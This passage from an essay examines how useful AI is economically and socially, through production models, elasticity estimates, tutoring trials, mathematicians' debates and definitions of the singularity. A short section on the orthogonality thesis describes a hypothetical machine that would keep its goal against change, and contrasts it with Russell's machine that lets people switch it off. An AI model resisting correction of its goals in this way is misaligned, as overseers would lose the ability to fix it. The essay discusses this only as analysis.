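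Slow adoption can be wrongly blamed for disappointing results. A report that Kording and Marinescu cite found that 40% of firms had introduced general-purpose language models but only 5% had succeeded with custom AI tools. The firms may have been slow to change, or the tools may not have been good enough. If the tools were not good enough, the obstacle would be capability, and a better model would remove it. Comparing firms that received a better model with similar firms that kept the old one would help to decide between these explanations.

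### Weak links

In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. The economist Michael Kremer later used the O-ring as a model for production in general, where one bad component can spoil the work of all the others. Economists call such components weak links.

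Weak links help explain why computers have not had a larger effect on output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix, a grid of numbers, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of the published version of Jones's essay, average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate.

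This history can support two forecasts. AI may be the next in the series of inventions needed to keep growth at 2%. Or it may accelerate growth, because AI with capable robots might take over nearly all the remaining weak links, which no earlier invention could do. Jones thinks growth may well accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the two groups' disagreement about growth largely to the importance economists give to such bottlenecks.

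### A model with physical and intelligence inputs

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, turn this idea into a simple model of the economy that divides production into a physical part and an intelligence part. Intelligence tasks can be done remotely, such as writing a contract. Physical tasks need someone or something present, so surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they take a lot of thought. Production needs both parts, just as a meal needs both a recipe and a cook, and a better recipe improves the meal only up to a point.

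Output Y depends on the physical input P and the intelligence input I:

Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight τ, between 0 and 1, measures how important the physical input is, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, like recipes and cooks. When ρ is between 0 and 1, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, like trains and buses.

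As an illustration, give both inputs a weight of 0.5, hold P at 1 and increase only I:

| Intelligence input I | Output if ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | Output if ρ is close to 0 (σ close to 1) | Output if ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Without limit | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

With ρ = −1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/P + 0.5/I). As I grows, 0.5/I shrinks towards zero, and output approaches 1/0.5 = 2. The first tenfold increase in intelligence raises output by 82%, but the second raises it by only 9%. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. With ρ = 0.5, by contrast, the second tenfold increase multiplies output by seven.

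A ceiling on output need not be low. Kording and Marinescu's baseline sets ρ at about −0.67 and gives the physical input a weight of only 0.2. With P fixed at 1, output rises from 1 to about 4.4 when I reaches 10, to 8.7 when I reaches 100, and towards a ceiling of about 11. They chose the weight to illustrate a pattern in wages rather than measuring it, so 11 is not a forecast. But the example shows that output can grow enormously before it levels off, so their conclusion that AI's effects are "ultimately bounded" does not settle how large those effects will be.

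Their argument also depends on P growing slowly, and the physical economy is changing much more slowly than AI. The price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months, which makes it roughly 1,000 times cheaper after five years. Total capital input in the United States has grown by 3.4% a year, or about 18% in five years. The price of industrial robots fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing.

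But intelligence can also add to the physical input. Engineers with better AI might design cheaper robots, which could help build factories. In the formula, P would then rise along with I, raising the ceiling. Kording and Marinescu accept that cheap, capable robots would move the boundary between the two kinds of work. They expect some tasks to remain for people because of cost or regulation, and think the same model would then apply, with those tasks as the bottleneck.

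### How easily intelligence can replace other inputs

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence inputs. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, the middle of a range that other economists estimated for capital and labour in American manufacturing. They reason that capital resembles a physical input and labour an intelligence input. The analogy is rough because factory workers do physical as well as mental work, and much modern capital is software.

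The choice matters a great deal. If AI supplied an unlimited amount of an input that now earns a share s of all income, and everything else stayed the same, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), for any σ below 1. The formula gives these increases in output:

| Elasticity σ | Unlimited software (2% of income) | Unlimited cognitive work (50% of income) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 19% |
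| 0.3 | 0.9% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 183% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 1,500% |

Unlimited software makes little difference in any row, because software is a small part of the economy. Unlimited cognitive work could add a fifth to output or multiply it by sixteen, depending on the elasticity. Conversable Economist reports a 19% gain from one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, or half of all inputs. In this formula, that gain corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would double.

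In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a low elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.3, partly because published estimates for capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates reflect companies' ability to switch tasks from people to machines, so they should be higher than the elasticity between the tasks themselves. Jones and Tonetti also consider the share of income paid for computers. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so many as prices fell that this share kept growing. It rose to about 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously.

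This is probably the best evidence for complementarity, since it concerns a technology that handles information and became much cheaper. But a computer in 2000 could do only a narrow range of tasks and needed a person to operate it. An AI agent that can operate the computer may be able to replace that person, in which case the past elasticity would be too low. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Their alternative, in which the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, eventually leads to explosive growth.

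Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* argues for a much higher elasticity. It classifies 34% of US job tasks as doable remotely and considers elasticities from 0.5 to 10 between remote and other work. Even at 0.5, it finds that automating the remote tasks could roughly double the economy, whereas the formula above gives an increase of about 50% for a 34% share. Most of the difference comes from the paper's assumption that half of the displaced remote workers move into physical jobs. At an elasticity of 10, the economy grows more than tenfold.

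One argument for the high values comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet output fell by only about 9%, less than many economists had expected. But an accountant working from home does the same accounting as before. The switch shows that many tasks can be done from home, but it gives little evidence about whether more accounting could make up for fewer cooks. Epoch AI acknowledges a version of this objection and replies that, if more tasks can be done remotely, AI can automate more of them. That would make the gain larger but wouldn't justify the tenfold estimate, because with an elasticity of 0.5, even a remote share of 60% would multiply output by only 2.5.

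Epoch AI also cites estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour. Most lie between 1 and 3, though the true value may be nearer 4. These estimates probably overstate how well AI can replace physical workers, because a model on a server can't wait tables, as a lawyer who loses a job can.

Even in AI research, where the data are relatively good, the answer depends on how one measures the inputs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers' work. Measured by raw computing power, the elasticity is 2.58, which implies that clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. But experiments at the scale of the largest current models have become more expensive, and when the input is measured by how many of them a company can run, the elasticity is statistically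 indistinguishable from zero, which implies that researchers can't make up for the shortage. On the whole, the evidence for complementarity seems stronger than the evidence for substitution in the economy as it is now, but it is much less informative about an economy in which AI can also design and direct machines.

### Intelligence and success among people

Psychologists have studied for a century whether more intelligent people do better at work. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain why their 2022 estimate of this correlation is only 0.31.

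The difference comes mainly from a statistical correction. If a company hires only applicants with high test scores, its employees' scores will differ too little to predict much, just as height predicts little among professional basketball players. Researchers therefore raise the correlation to estimate what it would be among all applicants. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom companies had mostly chosen in other ways. This selection had not narrowed the range of scores much, so the usual correction was too large. Some psychologists object that leaving the correction out is also a judgement call. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and estimates the correlation at 0.22.

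Suppose an applicant scores higher than 84% of the others on a test of mental ability. If test scores correlate with job performance at 0.51, the best guess is that this person will do the job better than about 70% of them. At 0.31 the figure is 62%, and at 0.22 it is 59%. Intelligence helps, but most of the differences in performance remain unexplained. Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews, at 0.42, and tests of job knowledge, at 0.40, predict performance better than general ability does. Employers can therefore best judge whether someone can do a job by asking about that job, and the same is probably true of AI.

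A correlation doesn't show whether each additional point of intelligence is worth less than the one before, so researchers have to look at people near the top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score that about 84% of people fall below. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just beneath them. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), one of the three researchers suggested that luck and social background probably played a major role. The university also notes that the study covered only Swedish men and measured only cognitive skills.

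*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary draft, found no plateau in Finland. It used military tests similar to Sweden's and measured earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings scored on average at the 68th percentile of ability, and men in the top 1% of earnings scored on average at the 80th. The link between ability and earnings became steeper near the top, and Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different.

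Both comparisons show the average ability of people at each level of earnings, but whether returns diminish depends on how much more people earn as their ability rises. These can differ. If a few men became rich by inheriting a business, they would lower the average ability of top earners without making ability less valuable to everyone else. When Terviö reversed the comparison, average earnings rose with ability all the way up, and faster near the top. He also cites a study of inventors in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a spatial reasoning test had filed patents, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. Returns to ability therefore seem to increase for invention.

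The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that intelligence matters much more for nations than for individuals. One extra IQ point is associated with about 1% higher wages for a person, but about 6% higher income per head for a country. He suggests that more intelligent people save more, cooperate better and support better policies, so much of the benefit goes to their neighbours. If he is right, studies of individual workers understate what widespread access to intelligent machines could do. But the data on national IQ are poor, and rich countries can afford the schools and nutrition that raise test scores, so income may cause much of the difference in IQ.

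All of this evidence, including the Swedish wage data, comes from within the human range. The difference between an average person and a genius is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a person, so how much a machine could gain by going far beyond human intelligence is a separate question.

### Whether intelligence has a natural limit

Chollet, who proposed the definition based on efficient learning, suspects that intelligence has little room left to improve. In posts that Smith quotes, he describes it as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because once the ball is round enough, any improvement is slight. He accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but thinks people can mostly get these from tools.

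Chollet's idea differs from intelligence saturation in Kording and Marinescu's model, where thinking could improve forever but a shortage of physical inputs would make the improvement useless. If Chollet is right, the thinking itself would stop improving. For example, if a level of an ARC-AGI-3 game takes at least ten moves, no amount of intelligence will let a player finish it in nine. Astra already needed only about half as many moves as the median person who completed a level, so its successors have less room to improve on these games than it did.

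The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see another limit in forecasting. Many events are partly random, so even the best possible forecaster will often be wrong. They call this irreducible error and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, illustrates how more intelligence could bring less than proportional gains. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. One who says 60% scores 0.22 on average, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, averages 0.21. The forecaster who says 60% achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over the one who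 says 50%, and even the perfect forecaster's average is still far from zero.

Results so far fit either view. On the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench in October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101 (lower is better). Models were improving steadily, and the institute projected from the trend that they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since then. But a tie would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they predict only that AI won't pull far ahead. A large and lasting AI lead over teams of superforecasters would refute that prediction, while a plateau just above human level would support it.

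Better data and more computing can also reduce some of the error that is called irreducible. Someone with satellite images and a fast computer may be able to predict an event that looks random to someone with only a newspaper. Weather forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade in this way, but the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors still eventually ruin any forecast.

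Mathematics is evidence against a general limit on performance near the human level. Mathematicians had failed to settle the Jacobian conjecture for 87 years before an AI model disproved it, as Smith reports on Noahpinion. Smith also suggests that people may be close to the maximum at a few things, such as everyday judgement. He observes that the mathematician Terence Tao sounds superhuman on mathematics but like "a fairly smart normal dude" on where to get lunch. So the limit may differ by task, close to human performance for choosing restaurants and very far above it for proving theorems. The effect on output depends on which kind of task is more common in the economy.

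### Gains without greater intelligence

Smith's main reply to Chollet is that companies can copy an AI, however clever it is. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, but companies can add more machine thinking by building data centres, and can pay for them with the earnings from existing ones. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city.

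Windows on Theory roughly calculates how much output would rise if AI agents joined an economy with 160 million human workers, holding capital and technology fixed and using an elasticity of 1. Ten million AI workers would raise output by about 4%, 50 million by about 18%, and 160 million by about 50%. The AI workers need not be cleverer than the human ones. But output grows by a smaller percentage than the workforce, because the extra workers share the same buildings and machines.

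Copying therefore answers Chollet well but Kording and Marinescu only partly. In their model, I is the total amount of intelligence at work, so a million copies of an ordinary mind increase it just as a better mind would. They also run into the same shortage of physical inputs, which is why Smith's argument also depends on robots. He expects better batteries to help by making it easier to run machines unplugged.

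His other examples concern data rather than copying. He thinks many regularities in nature and society may be too complicated for a person to grasp but simple enough for a machine to use. His main example is language. Linguists searched for its rules for decades with limited success, and then language models learned to write fluently, though no one can state the rules they follow. Turbulence, plasma or economies might be similar.

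AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, is a real example. A protein is a chain of chemical units that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding one shape by experiment could take a laboratory months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of units, and its public database contains more than 200 million predicted structures. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold can't do unrelated tasks such as holding a conversation or planning a trip, so, like Deep Blue, it would have very little intelligence by Legg and Hutter's formula.

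A narrow system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can be extremely useful if it does one thing that many people need. However, the stages of work it doesn't speed up still limit its effect on output. Knowing a protein's shape can help a company find a drug sooner, but the company still has to make the drug and test it on patients for years. Faster prediction has shortened one stage of that process and left the others about as long as before.

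### What AI has added so far

Software should be among the first industries to show large gains from AI, because programmers adopted it early and their product needs no physical materials. Two studies from 2026 found that much more code does not necessarily mean much more software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

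Weak links could explain a gap of that size. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and design, review and testing take the rest. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, each release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, so the team can release 30% more. Even if writing code took no time, the team could release only 56% more unless it also sped up the other work.

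*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging, since careless work would probably have led to more reversals. But developers can also double their number of changes by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the paper's title points to human review as the next bottleneck.

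Any gains are harder to detect in the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti review forecasts of extra productivity growth over the next decade that range from less than 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points a year. After ten years, the economy would be between about 1% and 7% larger than it would otherwise be. For comparison, Kording and Marinescu report that computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point a year to growth at their height in the 1990s and 2000s.

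In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. Most of the money goes on imports, which add nothing to American output. The 0.3% measures the effect of constructing and equipping the buildings, and doesn't depend on whether the computers are used. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

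## Useful to whom: the user, the economy and society

People may call an AI system useful because it gives its users what they want, because somebody pays for it, because it raises measured output, or because it leaves people in general better off (social usefulness). All four often occur together. For example, a farmer might buy a program that spots crop disease early and then harvest more wheat, which makes bread cheaper. But each can also occur without the next, so even a large rise in output would not prove that AI had made people better off.

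### From a satisfied user to a better-off public

Someone who plans a holiday with a free chatbot gets what they want, although nobody pays for the advice.

Paying for AI doesn't always raise a country's output either. Economists usually measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the final goods and services a country produces. GDP leaves out things that businesses use up in making other things, so the steel in a car doesn't count twice. Suppose two shoe companies each pay an AI company $1 million for better advertising, but the campaigns cancel out and both sell as many shoes as before. The AI company's sales add $2 million to GDP, but the shoe companies' contribution falls by the same amount because their costs have risen, so GDP stays the same. Both companies may still have been right to pay, since either would have lost customers by stopping alone.

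GDP can also rise without making anyone better off. Suppose two people getting divorced each pay $1,000 for an AI service to argue their claim to the house. Household spending counts as final consumption, so GDP rises by $2,000 if they would otherwise have saved the money. But if both sides' arguments improve equally, the house probably goes to the same person who would have got it without the AI.

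Elections and job applications are also contests in which one side's gain is another's loss. An AI that writes excellent application letters helps the first applicant who uses it. Once everyone uses it, there are no more jobs than before, and employers have more letters to read. Some contests have wider benefits. In court, for example, better arguments on both sides may help a judge reach a fairer decision.

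### What GDP leaves out

GDP misses many benefits that nobody pays for. A family that pays a translator $50 to translate a grandmother's letters adds $50 to GDP. If a free chatbot translates them instead, the family can still read the letters, but GDP is $50 lower unless the family spends the money on something else.

GDP may leave out large benefits to users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) estimated in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* that the median American would want about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. Very little of this value appears in GDP, because search engines are free and the advertising that funds them is mostly a business expense. Small estimates of AI's effect on GDP could similarly miss much of what people gain from free chatbots.

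However, the amount of money people want for giving something up does not always show how much good it does them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Half of the users wanted $100 or more to leave, yet those who left reported slightly greater well-being than those who stayed. GDP may therefore leave out the harms of free services as well as their benefits.

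In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) warns that AI could widen this gap, because systems that recommend and persuade can create some of the wants they satisfy. A user's satisfaction would then be poor evidence of benefit. Ruan still treats GDP, prices and profits as partial signals of value, which is reasonable because people in richer countries generally live longer and more of them can afford a doctor.

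### The machine's objectives and people's objectives

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell defined machines as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their own objectives, and beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve ours. A chess program that beats a seven-year-old in ten moves has achieved its objective, but the child's parents may have wanted a program that would teach the child to enjoy chess. Legg and Hutter's formula measures only intelligence in Russell's sense, because it counts an agent's rewards whether or not they match anything people want.

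Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before doing anything drastic. It would also have a reason to let people switch it off, because if they wanted to, that would be evidence that it had misunderstood them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good objectives. A highly intelligent machine might, for example, have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

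Many people object that an intelligent enough machine would realise that counting sand is pointless, or that hurting people is wrong, and would change its goal. People do sometimes give up cruel aims after thinking about them. If there are moral truths, a machine better than people at finding truths should presumably find those too.

The usual reply is that knowing what is good differs from wanting it. A skilled con artist understands what the victims will feel and uses that understanding to deceive them. A machine whose only goal was to count sand would also have a reason to keep that goal, because it would count less sand if the goal changed.

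This reply succeeds if intelligence means skill at achieving goals, which is roughly how Bostrom uses the word. Someone who considers moral wisdom part of intelligence can still reject the thesis, but would have to call the sand-counter unintelligent even if it outwitted everyone. The thesis is also only about what is possible. A model trained on human writing and judgements may be quite likely to acquire humane goals, and only evidence about real systems can show how likely this is.

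### How a better system can do more harm

Suppose a company builds an AI to choose what people see on an app, and gives it the objective of keeping them there as long as possible. The figures here are invented:

| Content | Minutes per day on the app | Benefit to the user (−10 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 10 | 1 |
| News from friends | 30 | 6 |
| Posts that make the user angry | 60 | −8 |

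A social media feed might be designed to maximize the time users spend on it. A weak system can't predict what users will respond to, so it shows them random posts. A more capable one shows them news from friends because they stay longer for it, and they benefit. An even more capable one shows them posts that make them angry, which keeps them there twice as long but leaves them worse off than random posts would. Greater capability first raises the system's social usefulness and then lowers it, so good results from one system don't guarantee good results from a stronger one with the same objective.

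A system can also do harm while achieving what its user wants. A model that writes more convincing letters is more useful to a fraudster and worse for everyone else. In the skin rash example, the benefit was capability multiplied by other quantities, all of them positive. If one of them is negative because the system is working against people's interests, raising capability makes the result worse.

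Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence would be dangerous even in a machine whose goals matched ours. Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten their own survival. This comparison is weak evidence because Klotz chose groups of animals that lasted. Most species without general intelligence have died out, and humans are too recent to have lasted as long as horseshoe crabs. But he has a good point that ability increases the damage an agent can do by mistake, since even a person with good intentions could start a nuclear war.

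### AI tutors

An AI tutor that explains an algebra problem can help a student learn, but the student can also copy the answer and learn nothing. Several randomised trials in 2026 measured what happened in practice.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports on a course in mathematical proof where students could use AI for homework but not for an exam. During the period of early access, the 75 students who had the AI scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the 78 who got it later, after adjustment for earlier homework. On the exam, the early-access group averaged 69.95 and the other group 71.52. After adjustment for an earlier exam, the estimated effect of early access was a loss of 2.47 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 5.6 to a gain of 0.7. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the AI harmed learning, but it shows how students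 can get the better homework marks they want without any detectable improvement in what they can do alone.

Results were better when university instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses. According to *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), such tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 63rd percentile. The plausible range was wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. Most scores came from supervised written exams where students could not use AI. The instructors' designs may explain the better results, but the trials also differed in their courses and exams. To isolate the effect of design, researchers would have to give similar classes the same AI model and vary only how instructors set it up.

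*StudentBench* (2026) found that people preparing for the GRE, an exam for applicants to postgraduate study, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations in a British trial of a science tutor called Medly, but 31% of the 929 students never took the final test. The dropout rate was 33% in the group without the tutor and 28% in the group with it. The measured gain is therefore too low if the extra dropouts were mostly weak students, and too high if they were mostly strong.

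*Making AI Tutoring Productive* suggests a reason for the mixed results. In a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students, those with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer maths questions, but answered more accurately. The researchers argue that AI tutors improve learning only if students use them to reason through mistakes rather than to avoid effort. This is plausible and fits the results of the proof course. A more intelligent tutor could explain mistakes better but also do more of the students' homework for them.

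### What a proof is worth

Nearly everyone agrees that students in the tutoring trials ought to learn, but mathematicians disagree about how much good an AI does when it succeeds completely. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and 24 others, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for their primary goal, conceptual understanding.

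When only people could solve a famous math problem, a solution was a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would study and simplify the solution, sometimes until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI can now produce a solution without giving any person new insight, so the number of solved problems has become a worse measure of progress in understanding. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as for new proofs.

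The medallists also believe mass-produced proofs could do harm. Companies often announce results too quickly to isolate the new ideas or cite the people whose work they built on. Students have developed their skills on problems that AI might now solve for them. June Huh, one of the signatories, told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026) that society might become more productive in a narrow sense but lose the abilities that give production its meaning. Another signatory, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. According to Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Tao now describes companies racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society".

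The companies see the results as valuable. OpenAI's *Our new blog for science* calls faster scientific discovery one of the most impactful ways to make AGI benefit humanity. When OpenAI released three more major results in October, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. OpenAI thus accepts that having a proof is different from understanding it, but treats the proof as the first step towards understanding it.

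Some results can also be useful to people who don't understand them. One of the October results disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Anyone could use a faster method for solving these puzzles without knowing why it works. But a method that is faster only for enormous puzzles might have no practical use.

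Timothy Nguyen, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees with the medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects their objections to become less convincing over time. He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs in a similar way. The comparison is fair, but the mathematicians who wrote those pages presumably understood their own parts, while nobody may have understood any part of an AI proof when it first appears.

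In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration. He recalls trying, at about 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two positive whole cubes never add up to another cube. He noticed that the gaps between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61) grow by 12, 18 and 24, each six more than the last. This did not prove the theorem, but it helped him understand the subject much better when he studied it later. If an AI had simply given him the proof, he might have missed out on that understanding.

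Gowers's reason for not signing was that some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to understand. He considers both attitudes legitimate. If he is right, OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result is worth more for now to mathematicians who wanted the answer than to those who wanted to know why it is true, who may have to wait for an explanation.

The claim that AI proofs will damage mathematics is easier to test than the claim that understanding is the main purpose of mathematics. The medallists will have been right to worry if, in ten years, unread proofs have piled up and few young people have learned to do research, but too pessimistic if students are learning the machines' methods from good textbooks.

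### Whether social usefulness can be one number

Russell's definition of a beneficial machine refers to "our" objectives, but people have different objectives, and the same machine may help some and hurt others. Suppose a translation program saves 1,000 customers $50 each, and costs ten translators $4,000 each in lost income. Whether it benefits society depends on how one combines these effects:

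| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the money | $50,000 − $40,000 = $10,000 | Better |
| Give each translator's dollar double weight | $50,000 − $80,000 = −$30,000 | Worse |
| Count the people who gain and lose | 1,000 gain, 10 lose | Better |
| Consider only whoever loses most | Each translator loses $4,000 | Worse |

Each of these rules can be defended. Someone might give the translators' dollars more weight because losing a large part of one's income usually hurts more than small savings help. If the customers paid each translator $4,000 in compensation, each customer would still be $10 better off, nobody would have lost money, and the program would not be harmful under any of the rules. But the customers might not pay this compensation, even though their gains are large enough to cover it.

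Measuring value in money also leaves out some benefits and harms. A translator who receives $4,000 may still miss the work. Ruan defines value as a lasting contribution to people's ability to flourish, which includes their health, relationships and control over their own lives. Ruan also holds that gains of one kind cannot make up for a critical loss of another, and deliberately gives no universal formula.

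This reflects what people care about better than a sum of money does, but it makes hard choices no easier. A government that can afford an AI tutor or an AI nurse, but not both, still has to judge how much education is worth compared with health. Health services already make such judgements openly when they compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long patients live with how healthy they are. A single number can therefore help with a particular decision if people can see the weights and argue about them, but it can't settle disagreements about what the weights should be.

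The weights hardly matter for a tutor that helped every pupil equally at no cost, because it would be an improvement by almost any standard. They matter more if the tutor helped every pupil but helped the stronger ones most. Someone who mainly wants children to learn more maths would welcome that tutor, but someone who mainly wants to narrow the gap between pupils might not.

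## The singularity as a yardstick of progress

Some people judge AI progress by how close a singularity seems, rather than by test scores or benefits to the public. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value. Writers on technology use the word in at least four ways, and one kind could happen without the others.

### Four meanings

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. The philosopher David Chalmers treats this as the basic argument in *The Singularity* (2010), and most of the current debate is about it. Good's singularity concerns intelligence,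 but it also requires one kind of usefulness, because the machine must be able to design machines well.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He used it for the point at which minds greater than human ones shape events and people can no longer foresee what will happen. He said he would be surprised if this came before 2005 or after 2030. His definition depends on the gap in intelligence between the minds that shape events and the minds that try to forecast them. It makes a poor yardstick because people can usually still predict some of what will happen. An amateur playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but can safely predict that Carlsen will win.

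In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which covers technology as a whole, Ray Kurzweil argued that each generation of technology helps people build the next one faster. He set the singularity at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to far exceed all human intelligence. His singularity covers both intelligence and usefulness, since he expected medicine and manufacturing to change along with computing. However, much of his evidence is exponential curves, such as the computing power a dollar buys, and an exponential curve never becomes infinite. His date is therefore the point where he thinks the curve gets high enough to transform human life, and someone else could choose a different point.

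Economists usually use "singularity" to mean explosive growth in output. A common threshold is 30% a year, which is about ten times the recent world rate and would double output every 2.6 years. William Nordhaus, a Nobel prizewinner, proposed looking for signs of an approaching singularity in ordinary economic statistics, such as accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near, though his data predate current AI models. This definition concerns AI's usefulness, not its intelligence, and covers only the part of usefulness that GDP measures.

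### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers turned Good's idea into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
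4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

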